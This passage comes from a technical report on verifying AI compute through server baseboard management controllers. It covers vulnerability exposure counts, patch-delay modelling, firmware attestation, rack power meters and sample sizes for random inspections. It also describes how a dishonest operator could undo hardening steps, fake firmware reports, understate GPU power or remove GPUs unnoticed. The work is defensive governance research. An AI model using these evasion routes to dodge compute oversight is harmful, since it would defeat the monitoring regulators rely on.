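| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Devices that give out password data before login | 23,288 (19%) | 61,817 (47%) |
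| Easily exploitable without a login, through flaws known before the study | 2,481 (2%) | 10,776 (8%) |
| The same, including Moore's new findings | 28,785 (23%) | 38,119 (29%) |

Moore's count of internet devices that leak password data is within 6% of Lava's, which makes both more credible. The company networks did worse than the internet devices on every rate in the table. Part of the gap exists because the internet total still includes decoys, but excluding them would raise the 19% figure only to about 24%. Moore also suspects survivor bias, presumably because attackers or owners soon deal with the weakest devices on the internet. Neither sample is random, and companies that buy software for finding forgotten equipment may differ from those that don't.

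The last two rows matter most for patching because they show that new research raised the share of easily exploitable devices inside companies from 8% to 29%. Kerner describes the flaws as largely unpatched when Moore presented them, so an operator that had installed every available fix could still have become vulnerable that day, with no new fix to install.

Exposure has probably fallen since 2013, but not by much given 13 years of warnings. Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted over 35,000 exposed interfaces from Supermicro alone. An academic census that year, which Moore cites, found about 100,000 exposed controllers and classified roughly 40% of them as vulnerable. Exposure has since dropped by about a fifth if the right comparison is Moore's count of BMCs, or by about half if the right comparison is the number of devices that answer IPMI.

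### Firmware age and the end of support

No study seems to have measured firmware age across a large, representative fleet. The closest evidence is a by-product of Moore's password research, which found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations still using their factory password. Nearly all were iLO 4, and 269 of them (39%) ran the last version HPE released for that generation. At least 26 ran version 2.40, which predates the 2017 fix for the flaw behind the iLOBleed implant. Owners who never changed a password are probably slow to patch too, so iLO 4 servers as a whole may be better patched than this sample.

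Moore's data also give some indication of how long servers stay in use after their firmware support ends. Of about 14,600 HPE controllers that gave out an administrator's password data, 54% were iLO 4. That share is inflated because older controllers are more likely to have IPMI switched on. Even so, thousands of these servers are still in use, and owners who already have the final version will get a fix for the next serious flaw only if HPE makes an exception.

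A recent release date doesn't guarantee recent code, as the Lighttpd case showed. Moore found a 2025 build of Intel's BMC firmware whose web service is labelled with a version from December 2015. The developers may just not have updated the label, but a relying party would need a list of the components in each release to know that.

### How far this applies to AI clusters

Large AI operators usually keep their BMCs on closed management networks, so the internet counts don't describe them well. Cloudflare, for example, says its management networks are accessible only from within each data centre. Moore's figures for company networks are probably a better guide, but they cover all kinds of servers, and most AI servers are much newer than the iLO 4 machines.

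BMCs on closed networks sometimes become reachable from outside. If a BMC shares a port with the host and loses its settings, it can request a new address on whatever network the port is connected to. Kerner reports that some of the devices Moore found reachable through a web login with no password contained a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

Network isolation also does little against an attacker who is already inside the management network. Eclypsium rated the severity of the AMI flaw at 10 for a BMC exposed to the internet and 9.6 for one that an attacker can reach only from a neighbouring network. It warned that one intruder could send commands to every vulnerable BMC on the same management segment. An attacker could also exploit the flaw from the host, which is a particular concern where customers rent whole servers.

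Even an AI operator that can find flaws itself has to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix. In its notice on the flaw that CoreWeave's red team reported in 2026, Supermicro lists fixed versions for 23 motherboards but says it is still testing and validating the affected products. Supermicro also heads the list of boards, apparently by mistake, with CVE-2025-12006, the number of a different flaw from January. Software that tracks compliance by CVE number could therefore mark a board as fixed when it has only the earlier update.

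No AI operator seems to have published how long its own BMC updates take. A regulator could ask for this before setting any deadline.

### How often a BMC is vulnerable

A simple model shows how patching speed affects a governance agent. Suppose researchers disclose serious flaws in a BMC's firmware at random times, at an average rate of *r* a year, and each stays open for *d* days before the operator installs a fix. The share of time with at least one open flaw is:

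1 − e^(−*rd*/365)

If three flaws appear a year and each stays unpatched for 90 days, those periods add up to 270 days, or 74% of the year. Some of them overlap, and the formula allows for this, giving 52%. If the operator installs each fix within 14 days, the figure is 11%.

Three flaws a year is a reasonable guess for MegaRAC. Eclypsium alone disclosed eight flaws in it between December 2022 and March 2025, or about 3.5 a year. Not all of them would let an attacker take over the BMC, and they came in four batches, so an operator could have fixed several with one update. At two batches a year, the 90-day figure would be 39%.

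| Days from disclosure to installation | Example | Share of time vulnerable, at three flaws a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | A prompt operator whose manufacturer has a fix ready | 11% |
| 37 | Lenovo's fix for the AMI flaw, installed on the day of release | 26% |
| 51 | The same fix, installed within 14 days of release | 34% |
| 90 | An operator that waits for a training run to end | 52% |
| 141 | NetApp's fix for StorageGRID, installed on the day of release | 69% |

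A rule that binds only the operator therefore can't achieve the 11% figure if manufacturers take as long as Lenovo did. If a regulator also had to sign each release and took ten days to do so, the 34% in the third row would rise to 39%.

The percentages are averages over time, not across servers. If a site's 1,250 servers all run the same firmware, they become vulnerable together, so a figure of 52% means the relying party should expect the entire site to be vulnerable on about half of all days. Buying several brands would spread the risk, provided they don't all use AMI's code.

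The model is optimistic in two ways. It counts time from disclosure, although an attacker or operator may have found the flaw earlier. It also assumes that every fix works, which wasn't true of Supermicro's first repairs to its update check.

### Federal deadlines

In June 2023, the US National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on hardening BMCs, which recommends isolating them on their own network and checking regularly for updates. Moore notes that a separate directive the same month gave federal agencies 14 days to deal with management interfaces exposed to the internet.

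The deadline for the AMI flaw came from another directive, BOD 22-01, which required civilian federal agencies to fix any flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by a set date. CISA counted from the day it listed the flaw rather than the day AMI fixed it, so the deadline fell 127 days after the fix. By then, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, agencies had to apply the vendor's mitigations, or stop using the product if none were available.

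StorageGRID's owners had no fix by the deadline. NetApp told them to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict who could reach it. Unplugging the port is a sound way to protect a storage system, but on a governed server it would cut off the agent. A dishonest operator could cite each new flaw as a reason to disconnect its BMCs, and security advice would often support doing so.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws faster and allows them to defer others. It replaces BOD 22-01 and gives agencies 3, 14 or 60 days depending on the risk, or until the next system upgrade for the least serious flaws, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities in as Little as 3 Days*. The risk depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether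 they can automate the attack, and how much damage it can do.

The directive doesn't bind private AI companies, but FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. A government could similarly make prompt patching of governed servers a condition of an export licence or a cloud contract.

### What a patching duty for governed servers would need

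The federal risk factors would rank some flaws wrongly for compute governance. A BMC on a closed network has no public exposure, so a flaw that only an administrator can exploit would probably get one of the longer deadlines, even if the administrator is the party under scrutiny. A governance rule should give the shortest deadline to any flaw that lets an administrator, or someone with root access to the host, run code on the BMC.

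Manufacturers and operators would each need a deadline. The manufacturer's could run from the day the firmware's author supplies the fix, and the operator's from the day a signed release for its server model is available. If manufacturers had faced a 30-day limit in 2025, HPE would have met it and Lenovo would have missed it by a week.

Operators should be able to update in stages, for example 1% of servers in the first two days and the rest within 14 days, to limit the damage from a faulty release. A relying party could allow more time for a server in the middle of a long training run, but it should treat that server's reports as weaker evidence until the server is updated. If an operator has to disconnect a BMC as a stopgap, it should notify the relying party first and accept another check in the meantime, such as a site visit or an external power meter.

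A dishonest operator may not want the fix, so the relying party would have to verify the installed version independently of the BMC's report. It should also treat a missed deadline as grounds for an inspection.

The rule also has to cover servers that no longer get fixes. A chip seller or export-control authority could require manufacturers to support BMC firmware for as long as the GPUs remain controlled, which may be longer than manufacturers now plan. When support ends, the operator could move the GPUs to a supported server or, on designs with a removable management card, replace the card. If the operator does neither, the relying party should stop trusting that server's agent and go back to physical inspection.

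## Testing whether a BMC's reports can be relied on

A relying party can't test a BMC just by querying it, because altered firmware can return whatever the operator wants, as iLOBleed showed by faking firmware upgrades. A better acceptance procedure starts by closing the easy ways into the BMC. The relying party then gets evidence about the firmware from a separate chip and compares the BMC's reports with measurements the BMC doesn't control. It should do all of this before approving a server model and repeat parts of it for as long as it relies on the reports.

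### Closing the easy ways in

CISA (2023) noted in announcing its BMC guidance that organisations often overlook passwords, updates and network separation on their BMCs. Moore lists the most useful steps for securing BMCs in order of priority, beginning with IPMI. An operator can later undo each step.

| Step | What it prevents | How the operator could quietly reverse it | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
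| Turn off IPMI and use only Redfish | Most known attacks that need no login | Change a BMC setting | Scan from inside the management network at random times |
| Close or filter the in-band host channel | Control of the BMC from the host without a password | Change a BMC setting, or reload a blocked driver on the host | Try the channel from the host during an inspection |
| Give each BMC its own username and random password | One stolen password opening many BMCs | Reset the accounts to a shared password | Hard to check from outside |
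| Put each BMC on its own isolated network segment | One compromised BMC attacking its neighbours | Change the network switch's settings | Test from another segment which BMCs respond |
| Use the dedicated management port | Exposure through the host's network connection | Send one command to the BMC | Inspect the cabling and scan the host's network |

The command that moves a BMC back to the shared port requires an administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco controllers, but only the lower "Operator" level on Huawei controllers.

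Moore has published a scanner, OOBscan, that could do much of the network checking. None of its 116 checks is classed as destructive, and a few need a login. The relying party would need a connection inside the operator's management network to use it. A network scan can't show whether the host channel is open, but HPE says that iLO 6 on its servers has a Redfish property that gives the channel's state. Checking this property would reveal a channel the operator forgot to close, although altered firmware could return a false value.

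The CISA guidance also recommends limiting or blocking BMCs' internet access, with an exception only for update traffic if the BMC needs it, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. A governance agent would need another exception, for outgoing connections to the relying party. The operator's firewall could allow the relying party's address and still block everything else.

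These steps mostly protect an honest operator from outsiders. They constrain the operator only if the manufacturer builds them into signed firmware and the relying party has proof that the BMC is running that firmware.

### Getting evidence from a separate chip

Many servers have a TPM, but it may record only what the host started. According to Industrial Cyber, the guidance warns that TPM attestation is ineffective against a compromised BMC, and that a server with a TPM may still have nothing that collects integrity data about the BMC. The relying party needs a chip that measures the BMC's own firmware.

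One way to produce this evidence is measured boot. Secure boot refuses to run software with a bad signature, whereas measured boot records what ran. Before each stage starts the next, it calculates a hash of the next stage's code and adds it to a protected register:

new value = hash(old value followed by hash of the next stage)

Later software can add to the register but can't restore an earlier value, because that would require reversing the hash. The register resets only when the device restarts. The first stage has to be unchangeable, because altered code there could record false hashes for everything that follows.

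An outsider can request such measurements through SPDM, in the same way as signed evidence from a GPU or network card. On an Nvidia switch tray, a separate root-of-trust chip attests to the BMC's firmware. Nvidia describes the requests, and Nvidia's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes the expected values:

1. The root-of-trust chip calculates a SHA-384 hash of the BMC's firmware image. It also measures its own firmware.
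2. The BMC passes on the relying party's nonce, and the chip signs it and the measurements with its private key, using the ECDSA P-384 algorithm.
3. The relying party checks the signature and certificates, then compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware release.

As with GPUs, a compromised BMC could forward the request to another machine, so an inspector should record at installation which root-of-trust chip belongs to which server.

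Nvidia makes the chip, issues its certificates and publishes the reference values. A treaty inspector who distrusts Nvidia could build the firmware from source code that both sides have reviewed and calculate the expected hash independently, but would still depend on Nvidia for the certificates.

Every relying party should also keep its own list of acceptable hashes. An old release with a known flaw still matches its published hash, and so does a genuine release without the governance agent. The list should include only hashes of releases that contain the agent and meet the patching deadline.

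A matching hash shows that the chip measured the expected firmware, but several problems could remain:

- **A flaw exploited after boot.** Someone who exploits a flaw like those that Nvidia's researchers found in AMI's firmware can change the running program in memory without changing the firmware image or its hash.
- **Data outside the image.** The hash may not cover settings and other writable files, so the relying party should ask exactly which parts of the flash chip each measurement includes.
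- **False readings from other components.** Genuine firmware will pass on an incorrect serial number or power reading that it receives from a component.

The relying party could ask for a BMC restart and collect a report right after it. A restart clears changes that exist only in memory, which helps against an outside attacker who has lost access, but a dishonest operator could repeat the attack after each restart.

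### Which servers support it

A manufacturer that advertises SPDM support may mean only that its BMC can check other components. A party relying on a governance agent needs to know whether another chip can attest to the BMC itself.

| Product | Evidence available | Does it cover the BMC's firmware? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia switch trays | Signed measurements from root-of-trust chips | Yes, along with the switch chips, startup firmware and a programmable chip |
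| Nvidia BlueField cards | Signed measurements through the card's Redfish service | Yes, for the card's own BMC, which is separate from the server's |
| HPE servers with iLO 6 or later | Signed measurements from components that support SPDM | Not in HPE's published example, which covers a storage controller |
| HPE Gen13 servers with iLO 8 | A hardware root of trust, firmware checks while running and automatic recovery | HPE advertises these protections, but they aren't the same as signed evidence for an outsider |

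Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists a separate root of trust for the BlueField card's BMC. Neither Nvidia example is the main BMC of a GPU server, so a relying party would still need to test the servers it wants to monitor. Before approving a server model, it should ask for a sample signed measurement of the BMC's firmware, whoever the manufacturer is.

HPE lets an administrator set a policy that stops the host from starting if a component fails its SPDM check. This helps against counterfeit parts, but the administrator could presumably reverse it. For newer servers, HPE's *Embedded compute security* also advertises protection for telemetry and logs. A relying party should find out whether that protection works against the server's owner as well as outsiders.

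A hardware root of trust isn't a guarantee either. HPE introduced one with iLO 5, but researchers found a critical secure-boot flaw that let them load their own software, as Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny (2021) recall in *HPE iLO 5 security*.

NIST's Special Publication 800-193 is a useful checklist for comparing servers. In it, Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, sets out three functions:

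- **Protection** prevents unauthorised changes to firmware and important settings.
- **Detection** finds changes that happen anyway.
- **Recovery** restores the firmware and settings to a sound state.

Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* applies the guidelines to BMC firmware and gives hash comparison as an example of detection. The draft by Regenscheid (2017) lets an authorised person force a recovery even when nothing has gone wrong. On a governed server, an operator might use this to restore a genuine copy of the firmware that predates the agent. The relying party should therefore check which version the recovery copy contains and who can replace that copy.

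Many existing servers will fail some of these tests. The relying party can still use their reports, but it should treat them as the operator's own declaration and check them by other means.

### Cross-checking with meters and records

An electricity meter outside the server can reveal work that the BMC doesn't report. Suppose 12 of a site's 1,250 servers have GPUs running at 700 watts each, while their BMCs report 100 watts per GPU. With eight GPUs per server, the reports omit 4.8 kilowatts per server, or about 58 kilowatts in total.

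A meter on a single rack could detect this, but a meter for the whole site might miss it. If each server draws 10 kilowatts at full load, the servers together draw 12.5 megawatts. A site meter accurate to 1% could be wrong by 125 kilowatts, more than twice the hidden amount, and cooling equipment would add further uncertainty. An equally accurate meter on a rack of four servers could be wrong by only 0.4 kilowatts, much less than a discrepancy of 4.8 kilowatts from one server.

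The meter must also be independent of the operator. Many racks already have networked power distribution units, but these can have their own security flaws. Moore's internet scan found 875 exposed units, and the wider study confirmed nine findings in products from Eaton, a maker of power equipment. A regulator could install its own sealed meters or send someone to read them. The regulator should first record the normal difference between each rack's meter and its BMCs' readings, while an inspector confirms what is in the rack.

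Meters are much less useful for counting GPUs. If someone removes a GPU and the BMC reports it as present but idle, the rack's power falls by perhaps 100 watts or less. The relying party could ask the operator to run every GPU at full load for a few minutes, when a missing GPU would leave the rack's power about 700 watts lower than expected. But the operator might make up the difference with other equipment, so a load test can't replace an inspection.

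The seller's and repair centre's records provide a separate check on the count. Ansari also cites work that uses customs data to find intermediary countries used to evade export controls on chips. Such data could help investigators decide which buyers to examine, though it wouldn't identify the GPU missing from a particular server.

The best time to start these records is at delivery, before the operator can alter the machine. NIST (2022) describes a project in which organisations check that a computer's internal parts are genuine, using information the vendor stored in the device. HPE (2024) lists platform certificates and a tool for verifying them among its servers' security features. A relying party could run such a check on arrival and save the result as a baseline for later inspections.

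### How many servers to inspect

Inspectors can check some things in person that they can't confirm remotely. At each server, they could compare the GPU labels with the BMC's latest inventory, read the BMC's flash chip directly and examine any seals. Checking every server would be slow, so they would normally take a random sample.

Suppose 12 of the 1,250 servers report falsely and inspectors examine 230 different servers, chosen at random. The chance that they miss all 12 is:

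(1,238 ÷ 1,250) × (1,237 ÷ 1,249) × … × (1,009 ÷ 1,021) ≈ 0.086

They therefore have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. At half an hour per server, the work would take one team 115 hours, or nearly three weeks.

| Servers reporting falsely | Chance with 60 inspections | With 230 | With 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 32% |
| 5 | 22% | 64% | 86% |
| 12 | 45% | 91% | 99% |
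| 40 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of detecting missing GPUs depends heavily on how many servers the operator took them from. If it removes 40 GPUs by emptying five servers, 230 inspections have a 64% chance of detecting the removal, but detection is almost certain if it takes one GPU from each of 40 servers. The relying party can improve its chances by adding suspicious servers to the sample, such as those whose power readings don't match the rack meter.

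Larger sites don't need proportionally larger samples. At a site with 12,500 servers, of which 120 report falsely, the same 230 inspections have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them.

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every false report they examine. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of success in the original example falls from 91% to about 85%. Inspectors must also choose the servers themselves and keep each choice secret until they reach that server. Otherwise, the operator could move GPUs into the selected servers during the three weeks. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centres could also record movement between racks.

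Spreading inspections over a year would be less disruptive but find problems later. If inspectors visited 20 servers each month, chosen at random from the whole site each time, they would have a 44% chance of finding at least one of the 12 within three months and a 90% chance within a year. This schedule would suit an export-control authority looking for missing chips better than a treaty inspector trying to stop a three-month training run.

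One mismatch could still be a repair error. The inspectors should check the repair records and then expand the sample, starting with servers that the same technicians handled.

### Tamper evidence or tamper-proof equipment

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspection. A state laboratory might be able to defeat the protections on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be economically implausible. For companies and non-state groups, Ansari thinks it is enough to make evasion cost more than compliance. For states, the aim is to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find on the hardware or in the chip registry.

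This argument is weaker for BMCs than for AI chips, because a removable BMC card is quick to replace and one firmware bypass can work across a whole fleet without leaving a physical mark. Seals would need to cover both the case and the management card, and the relying party would also need attestation to detect firmware changes. HPE includes a switch that detects when the case is opened, but if the only record is in the BMC's log, altered firmware could delete it.

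Seals also create work for honest operators, who would need to log each broken seal and arrange a new one whenever a technician opens a server to replace a failed part. An unexplained broken seal should lead to a closer inspection, but it doesn't prove that anyone altered the BMC.

The main objection to Ansari's standard is that signs of tampering help only if someone inspects and penalties follow. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Ansari's own comparison, relies on states' consent and has no unilateral enforcement power. Physical inspections are also labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari cites a proposed framework for auditing AI whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, but its designers say that level isn't yet feasible.

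The penalty also has to be large enough to remove the expected profit from cheating. The 96 GPUs in 12 servers are worth about $2.9 million at $30,000 each. If an operator could sell them and keep the money even after being caught, a 91% chance of detection would require a penalty of at least $3.2 million. With only 20 inspections, the chance falls to about 18% and the penalty would have to exceed $16 million, while with no inspections, no penalty would be large enough.

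An agreement could also deter parties from refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that it could treat refusal as a violation in itself, or as grounds for presuming that the party has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would help only if the other parties were willing to act on a refusal.

Tamper-proof equipment would reduce the need for inspectors, but it would require server enclosures that still need research and engineering. Tamper evidence is therefore a more realistic standard for now, provided that whoever relies on the reports has a right to inspect the equipment and can penalize tampering. It works better for counting GPUs than for gating their use, because an inspector can still trace missing GPUs a month later but can't undo a finished training run.

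### The evidence each job needs

How much checking is needed depends on the operator as well as the job. A cooperative operator wants the reports to be accurate and fixes problems promptly. A careless one doesn't try to deceive anyone but may miss updates, lose records or leave IPMI on. A dishonest one will alter the BMC or the hardware if it expects to avoid being caught.

| Job | Cooperative operator | Careless operator | Dishonest operator |
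| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting GPUs | The BMC inventory, compared with purchase and repair records | The same, with records obtained directly from the seller and repair centre, alerts for missing data and a small sample of labels | Signed GPU identities, the manufacturer's full sales records and random inspections |
| Observing use | BMC power and energy readings, with checks for faults | The same, with checks on firmware versions and clocks, and comparison with rack meters | Attested BMC firmware, independent rack meters and declared work that the relying party can check |
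| Gating power | Valid leases and a successful shutdown test | The same, with network scans, proof of patching and repeated shutdown tests | Attested firmware with no route to an older version, seals on the BMC and GPUs, independent meters and unannounced inspections; even these may find a bypass only after the GPUs have run |
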